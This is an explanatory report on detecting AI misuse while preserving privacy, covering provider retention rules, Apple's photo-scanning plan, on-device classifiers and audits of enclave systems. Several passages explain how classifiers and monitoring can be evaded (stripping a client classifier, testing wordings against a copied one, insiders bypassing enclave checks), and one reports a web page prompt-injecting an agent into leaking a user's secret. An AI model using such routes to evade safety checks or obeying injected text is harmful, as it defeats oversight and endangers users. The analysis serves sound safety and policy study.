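The Stack reports that customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards must store data that Anthropic can monitor, but can do so under their own retention policies. If a customer deleted everything after a week, a month-long misuse campaign would be harder to recognise. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a minimum retention period or explain what happens when records are missing.

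### Patterns across customers

Both companies say they want to find misuse spread over several accounts. That should be possible when the accounts belong to one customer, because all its records are in one place. If three employees of a bank each ask for a different part of the same attack, the software can link their requests.

Linking requests from different accounts is much harder when the accounts belong to different customers. Suppose a group has stolen API keys from ten companies and sends a tenth of its requests through each. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's software can search all ten companies' requests for the name of the same target. With customer-held records, the software would need to open each company's storage with a separate key and compare what it found. A bank that insisted on holding its own records might not want its text compared with anyone else's. Neither company's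 announcement explains whether its software compares records across customers.

OpenAI could compare safety signals instead, but they contain very little information. Suppose it has 5,000 customers on this arrangement, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a false alert for serious hacking on any night. That makes about 100 false alerts a night, though the number will often be ten higher or lower. If the thieves set off ten more, the total of 110 would be within the normal range. A more detailed signal would make the comparison easier, but it would also reveal more about what customers are doing.

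### What a provider can do with two words

If OpenAI receives the signal "hacking, high" about a bank, the cause could be an intruder, a dishonest employee or the bank's own security team testing its defences. OpenAI can count the bank's alerts, slow down its requests, ask for an explanation or suspend the account, but it can't read the text to decide which response is appropriate.

If OpenAI accepts the bank's explanation, the bank has in effect reviewed its own conduct. If OpenAI suspends the account without getting one, it may interrupt an honest customer's work because of a false alarm, and false alarms can far outnumber correct alerts when misuse is rare. A provider will probably trust banks it knows and be quick to suspend small companies it doesn't.

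Customers who appeal can choose whether to share text, though the choice may be unpleasant. A law firm that has set off an alert with a client's confidential file could clear itself by sending the file to OpenAI, but it may not be allowed to. It can instead describe the file in general terms, but OpenAI might not believe the description.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers this approach technically sound because security software has long worked with derived signals. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he expects verification to be the difficult part. He describes the two companies' disagreement as one about evidence: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. In his view, the work of investigating moves to the customer rather than disappearing.

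A large bank can take on that work, but a twelve-person architecture practice may have nobody who understands a full alert about a suspected intrusion.

### Investigation and professional secrecy

The argument for letting the provider retain records is that an alert only starts an investigation. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, Anthropic still had to identify the targets and warn them. The targets were not the customers whose accounts the spies used, so alerts to customers would not have reached them. If every customer keeps its own records, each sees only its own part of a campaign, and no one can tell that forty companies have the same intruder. A provider that sells a model capable of such attacks can reasonably be expected to find out when one is under way.

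Thirty days is also a modest requirement by industry standards. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days too, unless a customer has approval for stricter terms.

The argument from professional secrecy is that disclosure itself is the harm, even if the reader is honest. A client who confesses something to a lawyer has not agreed to let a reviewer at a software company read it, even if the reviewer works in a controlled room and tells nobody.

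Automated flagging makes this worse because it most often picks out people whose work involves crime, poisons and security flaws. If a defence lawyer pastes in a client's account of how he sent out false invoices, a classifier may flag it as a plan for fraud. It may also flag a toxicologist's report on a fatal dose, or a bank's list of weaknesses in its own network. A reviewer who opens only flagged conversations will therefore see a disproportionate share of the most confidential ones.

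The case for secrecy seems stronger for an established law firm or hospital, which wants to catch intruders and has staff who understand the records and may lawfully read them. A provider has little reason to trust a new, unknown company to review itself, so the case for retention seems stronger there. Both providers are moving towards this division by offering customer-held records only to businesses they approve. Their announcements include no detection rates for the new systems, so it isn't possible to say how much misuse they will miss because of the change.

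### The exception for child-abuse images

OpenAI makes one exception to all its privacy options, including zero data retention and Private Retention. A classifier scans images and files when a customer submits them, and if it detects possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for a person to review.

OpenAI's reason is that American law requires companies to report such material when they find it. A report that gave only a category and a severity would not be much use, and a classifier's mistake could lead the police to an innocent parent with a photograph of a child in the bath, so someone has to look at the image before it is reported. American law has no comparable requirement to report a suspected fraud or a suspicious question about a virus, so OpenAI can leave those to the customer.

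The exception also shows that the limits of zero data retention come from company rules and the law. OpenAI's systems can read whatever the customer sends, so the company could also keep other kinds of flagged content if it changed its rules or a new law required it. Moving the model into an enclave would make keeping content harder, because the enclave's software would need a way to release the image.

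### Why consumers are left out

OpenAI's system is for businesses and for developers who connect their own software to its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says that data settings are not changing for personal ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. Anthropic's 30-day rule also still covers personal subscribers who use its most capable models.

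There are practical reasons for this. A business has a cloud account, encryption keys and often a security team that can investigate an alert about an employee. A person with a ChatGPT subscription usually has none of these, so an alert could only go to the person it is about. The provider also knows less about who that person is than it does about a business customer.

Bargaining power probably matters as well. The banks and law firms that objected could take large contracts elsewhere, and they had lawyers to explain which rules the retention policy would break. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce may want privacy just as much, but has no contract to negotiate. Meta's Incognito Chat gives such people more privacy than either business design, because it keeps no record that software could search later.

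## Can the user's own device do the checking?

Most consumers have no cloud storage or security team to look after their records, but they do have phones that can run a small classifier on a prompt before the app encrypts it, or on the reply after the app decrypts it. The user's privacy and the classifier's effectiveness against misuse both depend on what the phone does when the classifier finds something.

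### Warn, block or report

Suppose a restaurant owner types a request for fifty fake reviews, and a fraud classifier on their phone flags it. The app can warn the owner that fake reviews are illegal and let them decide whether to send the request. It can refuse to send it. Or it can send a safety signal to someone else, such as the provider or the police.

*Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) analyses 119 papers on checking encrypted content and distinguishes systems mainly by who learns the result. In a client-side spam filter, the phone runs a classifier sent by the service and moves suspicious messages to a spam folder, and the service learns nothing. If the service receives the result, the user has only partial privacy. Reporting to the service also breaks end-to-end encryption in the strict sense that Knodel and colleagues use, but warning the user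 does not.

| What the phone does | Who learns of it | If the user is honest | If the user is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Only the user | Can prevent a mistake, or a fraud against the user | The user ignores the warning |
| Blocks | Only the user | Sometimes stops a harmless message | The user rewords the message or changes the app |
| Reports | The provider, a parent, an employer or the police | A false alarm may lead to an accusation | The recipient can act, unless the user has changed the app |

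Of the three, only a report lets a provider ban someone. It also gives a hostile user the strongest reason to disable the classifier.

### Warnings already in use

The classifiers that already run on phones mostly warn the user. WhatsApp uses one for its scam warnings, and Google added similar warnings for calls and text messages to some Android phones in 2025. Google's classifier analyses the conversation on the device and looks for typical signs of fraud, such as a caller who asks for payment in gift cards. Because the user is the likely victim, they have no reason to tamper with the classifier.

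In August 2021, Apple announced a classifier for its Messages app that warns children before they view or send a sexually explicit image. A parent has to turn it on for the child's account. Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) explains that the company learns neither what the picture shows nor what the child decides. Mistakes do little harm, because a child who goes past a false warning sees an ordinary picture.

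In the original design, the phone would also notify the parents if a child under 13 went past two warnings, but it would not send them the image. Critics worried about gay and transgender children with hostile parents, and Apple removed the notification before it released the feature.

### Apple's plan to match photographs

On the same day, Apple announced a more ambitious system to find known child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which is meant to stay the same if someone slightly crops or resizes a picture, or makes it black and white. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

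Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and the threat review describe these steps:

1. Child-safety organisations give Apple hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, have submitted.
2. Apple encrypts the list and ships it as part of the operating system, so that every user has the same list and none can read it.
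3. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the encrypted list. The comparison uses private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that hides the result from the phone.
4. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package that holds the result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo.
5. Once an account has about 30 matches, Apple's servers can open the vouchers of the matching photos. They can't open any of the others.
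6. A second, different perceptual hash checks the low-resolution copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them.
7. If the employee confirms that they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with the police. The user can appeal.

The threshold in step 5 was a mathematical limit as well as a company rule. Suppose the threshold were two and the key to an account's vouchers were 7. The phone picks a straight line that starts at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each matching photo gives the server one point on it. The first match might give the point (1, 10). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it gives the server no information about the key. A second match gives (2, 13), and only one line passes through both points, so the server can calculate that the line starts at 7. For a threshold of 30,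 the phone would use a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

Phones would also have mixed in dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before it reached the threshold.

### How often would it have been wrong?

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the abuse database and got three false matches. It got none from about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be cautious, it then assumed one false match per million photos, more than thirty times the rate it had measured.

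At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match, so a system that acted on single matches would have accused many innocent people. If false matches occur independently, the chance of thirty stays below one in a trillion even for a library of five million photos, which agrees with Apple's claim of less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion.

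However, it is doubtful that accidental matches are independent. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and a perceptual hash is supposed to treat similar pictures alike. If one photo of a beach matched by accident, the next twenty might match too, unless the system counted them only once. The employee in step 6 would probably have caught the error by seeing that the photos showed a beach.

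Apple's figures cover accidental errors. Other researchers have tested what happens when someone tries to cause errors:

- **False matches.** Within weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple had anticipated this, and the second hash and the human reviewer were there to catch such pictures.
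- **Missed matches.** Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, altered images so that perceptual hashing no longer recognised them, although they looked much the same to a person. This worked for more than 99.9 per cent of images. Looser matching would make evasion harder, but the researchers estimated that it would probably flag more than a billion images a day.
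- **Hidden second purposes.** Jain, Crețu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose*, built a perceptual hash that detected copies of known images as well as a normal one does. It also recognised the face of one chosen person 67 per cent of the time.

Apple's reviewers would have provided some protection against a hidden purpose, because they would have seen an ordinary portrait and had no reason to report it. A system that sent matches straight to a government would lack this protection.

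### "Bugs in our Pockets"

In October 2021, fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a detailed case against Apple's plan and client-side scanning in general. They use the term for software on everyone's devices that searches for forbidden content and can alert someone else.

Their first objection is that this amounts to searching everybody without a warrant or any suspicion. Companies already scan what people upload to their servers, but a phone also holds notes and pictures that its owner never meant to share. Antivirus programs search a device too, but to protect the owner.

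They also argue that the search would not stay limited to child abuse. A program that matches pictures against a list works equally well with political cartoons, and only policy keeps them off the list. By 2021, the European Union was discussing terrorism and organised crime as further targets.

Another objection is that checking on the device creates security risks. A spy or criminal who gained control of the list, or of the organisations that compile it, could influence what millions of phones search for. Phones are also easier to attack than a company's servers, and the attacker may be a violent partner who knows the owner's passwords.

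Finally, Abelson and colleagues doubt that the reports would help much. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in the United States in one year, and only 1 to 2 per cent of child-welfare cases involve a child in imminent danger of serious harm. More automated reports could make the urgent ones harder to find. The researchers found no design that would substantially help the police without undue risk to law-abiding people.

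Apple had published replies to several of these points in its threat review. A single government couldn't add a cartoon to the list, because an organisation under another government would have to submit the same hash. Apple couldn't send a special list to one dissident's phone either, since everyone receives the same operating system, and outside auditors could check how Apple had built the list. The system searched only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos. Apple also promised to refuse any request to search for something else.

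These replies are fairly convincing on secret tampering. They are weaker against a government that openly passes a law, because Apple's promise to refuse is a policy decision, and a company can't always refuse to obey a law.

The two sides also compared the plan with different alternatives. In 2021, Apple could read most of the photos in iCloud, and its plan would have revealed less than an ordinary search on its servers, but more than storage that Apple couldn't read at all.

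Abelson and colleagues say that their analysis holds whoever the software notifies. That claim seems too strong for a phone that only warns its owner, because nobody else learns anything. They argue more convincingly that an update could later turn the warning into a report to someone else.

### The withdrawal

Apple postponed the plan in early September 2021 and never released it. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, dates its abandonment to December 2022. That month Apple also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, without the scanning. Apple kept the nudity warnings.

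In August 2023, Apple said that scanning people's private photos would create new ways for thieves to steal data, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others. Its critics had made much the same arguments two years earlier. According to Scheffler and Mayer, a university group that had independently designed a similar system in 2021 also became reluctant about it.

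### The European Union's proposed rules

The European Commission revived the idea in May 2022 in a proposed law against online child sexual abuse. The draft, which opponents call "Chat Control", included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that part, and so did the member states after years of negotiation (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

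Meanwhile, a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. In March 2026, Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and it expired on 3 April. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a replacement in July. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the replacement runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, but the Council does not consider itself bound to exclude them from the permanent law.

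The permanent law is still unsettled as of early December 2026. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants to allow searches only of individual suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known material. Talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats, and the next round is due on 8 December.

In late November, negotiators provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that the deletion could permit client-side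 scanning. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles hashes of abuse images, told the Irish government that children are at risk unless the two sides agree "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

The temporary law covers messages between people, so it appears not to apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. Its approach to text would also be hard to transfer to chatbots. The preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), allows software to look for patterns that suggest child abuse but not to deduce what a message is about. A classifier that checks prompts for fraud or weapons has to work out what they are about.

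### A harmful prompt is new text

Apple's system compared pictures with a list of ones already identified as illegal. No such list exists for harmful prompts, because people constantly write new ones, so detecting them requires a classifier that works from each prompt's meaning.

That makes errors far more common. In Min and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1.83 per cent of harmless prompts, about 600,000 times the rate that Apple measured for NeuralHash. A threshold of 30 flags wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who sent twenty harmless prompts a day would reach it through false flags alone in about twelve weeks. It would also miss a user who needed only a single dangerous answer.

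Simpler methods, such as searching for keywords, are less accurate. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that the European police agency Europol uses to search text. If every phone used this list, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. A language model can take context into account, but it needs more memory and computing power. Llama Guard is too large for most phones, but in 2024 Meta released a much smaller version that takes up 440 megabytes and can start returning a result within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone.

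A phone also can't compare its owner's messages with those of millions of other people, as email services do to recognise new kinds of spam. Unlike an enclave that deletes every chat, it could keep a history of its owner's chats and detect a request spread over several of them, though the owner could erase that history.

### A user who changes the app

When two people exchange encrypted messages, their devices are the only places where anyone can check the text. An AI chat is different because the model also has to process the text. If the model runs in an enclave, the provider can run a misuse classifier there, where the user can't tamper with it. A second classifier on the user's device would then add little protection against deliberate misuse.

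A client-side classifier would matter more under homomorphic encryption, where the server receives only encrypted text. But a determined user could remove the classifier from the app, or write a program that encrypts prompts and sends them directly to the server. The server couldn't detect this, because it would receive encrypted text either way.

The provider could require evidence that the device ran the check. Phone makers offer services that confirm that an app is unmodified, though someone with full control of a phone can sometimes get a modified app through. A cryptographic proof that the approved classifier had passed this exact prompt would be stronger evidence. It would also be much slower to produce than the proofs about update sizes in federated learning, which are already slow, because running a language model takes far more arithmetic.

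Apple's design partly avoided this difficulty by hiding from the phone which photos had matched, so a modified phone couldn't withhold only the incriminating vouchers. But private set intersection compares a hash with a list, so the method doesn't carry over to harmful prompts, for which no list exists.

A check that determined users can avoid may still catch careless ones. Facebook's millions of reports were about people who used a service that scanned its content, although they could have gone elsewhere. A classifier on the phone might deter a restaurant owner who had never thought of fake reviews as fraud. It would probably not stop the groups described in Anthropic's threat reports, who already used stolen keys and false identities.

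### A classifier that its targets can study

Anyone who has a classifier on their phone can copy it to a computer and test as many wordings as they like until one passes. The provider sees none of the failed attempts. With a classifier on a server, each attempt goes through an account that the provider can slow down or ban. Abelson and colleagues add that people may be able to extract some of a classifier's training data from a copy, which would be a particular problem if the data included dangerous instructions.

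The usual remedy is to change the classifier often. Email services retrain their spam filters every day. Apple, however, tied its list and matching software to new versions of the operating system so that researchers could inspect them and nobody could alter them secretly. A provider that updated its prompt classifier every night could respond faster to new tricks, but users would find it much harder to verify that the classifier still checked only for what the provider had announced.

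### Checking prompts on the device

Apple has used a system of this kind since 2025. Its Foundation Models framework lets other companies' apps use the language model built into recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. Safety checks on the device examine both the prompt and the model's response, and if either appears unsafe, the app gets an error message instead of an answer. Apple doesn't receive the prompt, so the request is blocked without being reported.

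On-device checking works for Apple because the language model also runs on the device, so neither the prompt nor the answer has to leave it. But a model small enough for a phone is much less capable than the best hosted models, so misusing it is less dangerous even without checking.

With hosted models, a client-side classifier seems most useful for people who want its help. It could warn a lawyer who is about to paste a client's name into a chatbot, or a pensioner whose question includes a bank password. An employer could also have it report to the firm's security team, because staff usually can't change the software on a company-managed laptop. The firm would then be reading its employees' prompts, but the provider still wouldn't see them.

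## Can outsiders verify what an enclave checks and reports?

People can copy a classifier from their own phone and test it, but they can't do this with one that runs in a secure enclave on a company's server. They have to rely on the company's description or on evidence that begins with remote attestation.

An audit of a private chat service would have to verify that the enclave reveals no more about a conversation than the provider has stated, and that the misuse checks the provider describes actually run. Most published work, including the audits of Meta's system, addresses the privacy question.

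### From source code to the user's phone

Suppose a provider publishes a program that answers prompts, runs a fraud classifier and then deletes everything. To be sure that only this program will receive their prompts, users depend on a chain of six links.

| Link | What it establishes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published source code | What the program does | Researchers have to work it out from machine code |
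| Reproducible build | This source code produced this exact program | The running program may differ from the published code |
| Measurement, a hash of the software that loads in the enclave | Which program started | Someone can swap the program unnoticed |
| Public log | Which programs the provider has approved | One user can get a special version that nobody else ever sees |
| Remote attestation | A genuine processor is running a program with that hash | The phone has only the provider's word |
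| An app that refuses unlisted software | Other programs receive no data | A mismatch has no effect |

Reproducible builds are the hardest part of verification to provide. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file. Two compilations of the same source often produce slightly different files, for example because each file records when it was created, and their hashes then differ completely. If the build is reproducible, researchers can read the code, compile it, and compare the hash with the one in the log. Otherwise, they can't use the hash to confirm that the logged program was built from the code they read.

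The log is a list that the provider can add to but can't secretly edit. The provider can still approve a harmful program, but somebody who checks the log can discover it later.

The app is also a weak point, since it usually comes from the company that runs the enclave. WhatsApp's source code isn't public, as Bakos Lang and colleagues noted in their audit for NCC Group, so most users have to trust that the app refuses to connect to an enclave that fails verification.

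Even a complete chain proves only which code is running, not that it is harmless (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026), so somebody still has to read the code and test the classifier.

### What the auditors found at Meta

Meta commissioned two audits of Private Processing, the enclave system that now runs Incognito Chat. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 person-weeks on it in February 2025, and NCC Group spent 115 person-days during the first half of that year. Both audits examined the feature that summarises unread WhatsApp messages, and took place about a year before Meta announced Incognito Chat.

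*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the Trail of Bits audit. The auditors found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards. But they also found 28 problems, eight of them severe, and several would have let a Meta insider bypass the protections.

Some problems arose because the enclave loaded files containing certain settings and a description of its hardware without including them in the measurement. An insider could have used either to run other code in the enclave, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Meta now strictly restricts the settings and includes the hardware description in the measurement.

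Other problems involved old or unreliable evidence. An attestation wasn't tied to the current connection, so someone who had broken into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Phones also relied on an enclave's own report of its security patches, and they accepted software from Meta's test logs, which nobody monitored. Meta fixed all three problems.

Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings, some of which overlapped with these. One was that the enclave had unnecessary network connections through which private data could have leaked. Another was that phones would have indefinitely accepted old enclave software with known weaknesses. Log entries for enclave software now expire after three weeks. Meta fixed 16 of the 21, and the other five were minor.

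Trail of Bits found 28 problems in its audit. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones open. Christakis and Swire write in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta remedied all eight severe problems before launch. But Hess and colleagues report that it fixed six fully and two only in part.

One of these two concerned the machines' identity. A phone could confirm that a genuine AMD processor had signed an attestation, but not that the processor belonged to Meta. Meta now publishes the identities of its machines in a log. This makes an unexpected machine easier to notice, but doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with a listed one.

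The other was the lack of reproducible builds. In the version that Hess and colleagues first examined, a single engineer could have added malicious code that Meta's own security staff would probably never have discovered. Meta has since automated its builds and tied each program to a record of its source, which helps it check its own engineers. Outside researchers still couldn't confirm that the source code matched the running program, and Trail of Bits wrote in April 2026 that full reproducibility remained challenging.

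Bakos Lang and colleagues similarly conclude that full verification would require open source code and reproducible builds for every part of the system. Until then, users have to trust Meta not to hide anything in the parts they can't inspect. They must also trust Fastly, which runs the relay, and Cloudflare, which keeps the log, not to help Meta cheat. Both companies' contracts are with Meta, so users' main protection is that getting caught would damage the companies' reputations.

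The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, is more critical. It objects that Meta has given researchers program files but the source code for only some components, and that language models are notoriously hard to audit even under ideal conditions. It also asks who will pay for the oversight. Funding matters because an audit covers the software at one moment, and Meta keeps changing it. Meta's page for security researchers, *WhatsApp Private Processing*, offers a way to check the hash of the deployed software, and Meta pays rewards for flaws that researchers report. The rewards will attract people looking for leaks, but it isn't obvious that Meta would pay someone for showing that a fraud classifier works badly.

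### Did the audits cover the misuse checks?

Meta asked NCC Group to assess seven promises, none of which is that a misuse check runs on every message. Six concern user control over the service, confidentiality and deletion of data, protection of individuals from targeting, limits on how anyone can use the data, and safeguards that stop the phone from interacting with altered software. The seventh is that researchers can verify the other six.

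The auditors examined parts of the checking. Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed the instructions for the Output Guard, the model that checks whether summaries meet Meta's standards, but Hess and colleagues did not comprehensively analyse its underlying software.

A user's phone verifies only the orchestrator, the program that receives the request. The orchestrator then verifies the enclaves that do the rest of the work. Hess and colleagues found that someone could make the orchestrator send a summary to the wrong kind of enclave, so the guard would never check it. Meta's fix rejects enclaves from unapproved logs, but at the time of the follow-up review, the orchestrator still didn't require a particular kind of enclave.

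They also found that an enclave would start even if it had failed to verify its secret files, such as model weights, and that users couldn't tell. Meta has fixed this, but it has not fixed a weakness in how it logs those files. The log contains a hash of their contents but not of their names, so an insider could make the enclave use a file for a different purpose from the one reviewers had approved. Meta replied that its secret files can't run code and that its internal controls limit the risk. This answer is more reassuring about privacy than about safety, since the wrong set of thresholds could weaken a classifier without containing any code.

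### Apple's published software

Apple publishes the program files for every version of Private Cloud Compute, its own enclave system, and gives researchers a virtual environment to run them in. When it extended the system to Google's data centres in 2026, Apple promised to do the same there and to let researchers use live machines in a research mode. But Apple has released only part of the source code, and its builds aren't reproducible.

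Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied the system from the outside. They reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to the service between December 2025 and early March 2026. The devices used the protocol Apple describes, and the answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests, as Apple had promised.

They also found that Apple's published source code includes a check on one of the credentials sent with each request, but the running service didn't appear to perform it. Apple sends this credential so that it can act against abuse in future, which it says it doesn't yet do, so the missing check may have had little practical effect. But someone who had read only the source code would have concluded that the check was running.

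Apple's research environment helps researchers study what the software does with data. It is less useful for judging whether the software catches misuse, because Apple hasn't published a description of its misuse checks that researchers could compare their results with.

### Proof that a check ran

A few research projects address the safety promise directly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model when its developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test:

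1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a set of test questions and a program for marking the answers.
2. The developer and the auditor each send their material, encrypted, to an enclave.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that links the score to hashes of the model and the test.
4. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, their device receives an attestation that the answer came from the model with that score.

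The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them, and it can't quietly replace the tested model with another. Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts for each of three tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. Most of the extra cost was due to their enclaves being unable to use GPUs. They expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the normal cost.

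A model's test score doesn't show whether a classifier checked a particular conversation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to provide evidence of such a check. The "guardrail" is a program, such as a safety classifier, that checks what an AI agent receives and produces. It runs in an enclave with the agent. The guardrail's code is public, but the agent's instructions can stay secret. For each response, the enclave signs a statement containing a hash of the guardrail program and a hash of the prompt and response. Anyone who has the conversation can verify the signature in about five milliseconds.

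Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed statement, and the response, and the verification detected every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each signed statement added a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical one that could run the agent without an enclave.

The result proves that a check ran, but Jin and colleagues warn against advertising it as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of its flags were wrong. The design also doesn't try to hide conversations from the company that runs the agent. In the experiments, the enclave sent prompts to outside companies' models, so it supported the safety promise but offered no privacy.

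*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts a monitor model in the same enclave as the private data and attests each run of the monitor separately, so a regulator can confirm which model produced which verdict. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove, without an enclave, that an answer came from a particular model given particular instructions. The proof hides the instructions from the user, but the provider still handles the user's text.

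In Jin and colleagues' example, a user distrusts a company and wants proof that it ran the check. A user who deliberately misuses the model, such as a restaurant owner who wants fifty fake reviews, would prefer that the classifier be off. In such cases, regulators and the public need the proof, and they need it for everyone's chats. The chain from source code to phone could provide it. If every program in the log sends every prompt through the classifier, and the app rejects all other programs, then no chat through the app can skip the check. A regulator would have to audit the listed programs and any thresholds they load, but wouldn't need to see any conversations.

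*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI systems in use, rates attested inference as "near-term", estimating that companies could comply with a legal requirement for it within two to three years. The necessary hardware is already on the market, and the remaining work is building it into the services people use.

### Publishing a classifier or keeping it secret

If a provider publishes its fraud classifier, anyone can confirm that it looks for fraud and not for political dissent. But fraudsters can also practise evading it in private, as they can with a classifier on their own phone. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their design, which requires a public guardrail. A dishonest company could find answers that mislead users but pass the check, and then present a valid proof.

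A secret classifier avoids that problem, but users can't tell what it looks for. As a compromise, Meta keeps model weights and prompts secret, publishes their hashes, and shows the contents only to contracted reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The public can see that a file has changed but has to trust the reviewers about what it does.

Enclaves may offer another compromise. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes auditing private material inside an enclave without publishing it. Schnabl and colleagues' secret tests could in principle work for classifiers too, since they say their approach extends to other kinds of AI system. An auditor might then report that a secret classifier caught 70 per cent of the fraud examples and flagged none of 2,000 criticisms of the government. That would be good evidence about the classifier's general behaviour, but poor evidence about whether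 it had a narrow hidden purpose. For example, the image-matching program's designers secretly built it to recognise one person's face, and an auditor who didn't know whose face to try would be unlikely to discover this.

A provider can also publish the code that decides what may leave the enclave while keeping the classifier secret. Suppose that code allows only a safety signal with one of eight categories and one of three severities. Including the case in which it sends nothing, there are 25 possible outcomes, so each check reveals less than five yes-or-no answers would. Researchers can confirm that limit without seeing the classifier, but they can't confirm who gets flagged or why.

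### When serious cases go to people

Some providers want a privacy exception for the worst cases. OpenAI said of its long-term plans for private chats that automated systems would look for problems, and a small, vetted team might see serious ones, such as threats to someone's life. Few people would object to that example, but there is dispute over what would stop the list of serious cases from growing to include such things as drug use, tax evasion or illegal protests.

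A provider whose enclave software can't send conversations to staff would have to add code to do so, and researchers can find that code in the new version. If the software can already send them in emergencies, the provider may need only a new classifier or a lower threshold to widen the criteria for sending them. Outsiders could see from the log that a file had changed, but if the file is secret, they couldn't tell whether the provider had corrected a mistake or added a new kind of offence to the criteria.

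One proposal is for enclaves to publish counts of these disclosures, signed so that the provider can't alter them. If a service that had been passing 40 conversations a month to its staff suddenly passed 4,000, journalists and regulators would have a reason to ask why. The provider might answer that misuse had increased, and the count alone couldn't show whether that was true. The count also wouldn't reveal that a provider had started to single out one journalist, because that might add only one to the total.

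*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would let that journalist find out. Anything derived from a user's data must stay in the enclave unless the enclave first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. A second enclave keeps these records, and the user can read them at any time. Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks that the service writes to the same log the user will later read, so the provider can't show the user a separate, sanitized log.

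In a demonstration, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger. The user found the disclosure in the log. An investigating agent inside the enclave then identified the cause and reported it to the provider without revealing the secret. Recording every disclosure slowed the agent by only 0.44 per cent in a test with frequent calls to outside services.

Shiina and colleagues discuss OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which searches customers' records and sends OpenAI only short signals. They argue that even restricted outputs carry information about the user and may reveal more than intended, so users should be able to inspect each one. Seeing the record would help a bank whose employee has triggered a false alarm, but it would hinder safety monitoring by alerting a criminal to the suspicion as soon as the provider learned of it. The design also leaves out computations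 that combine several users' data, which a provider would need to link related requests from different accounts.

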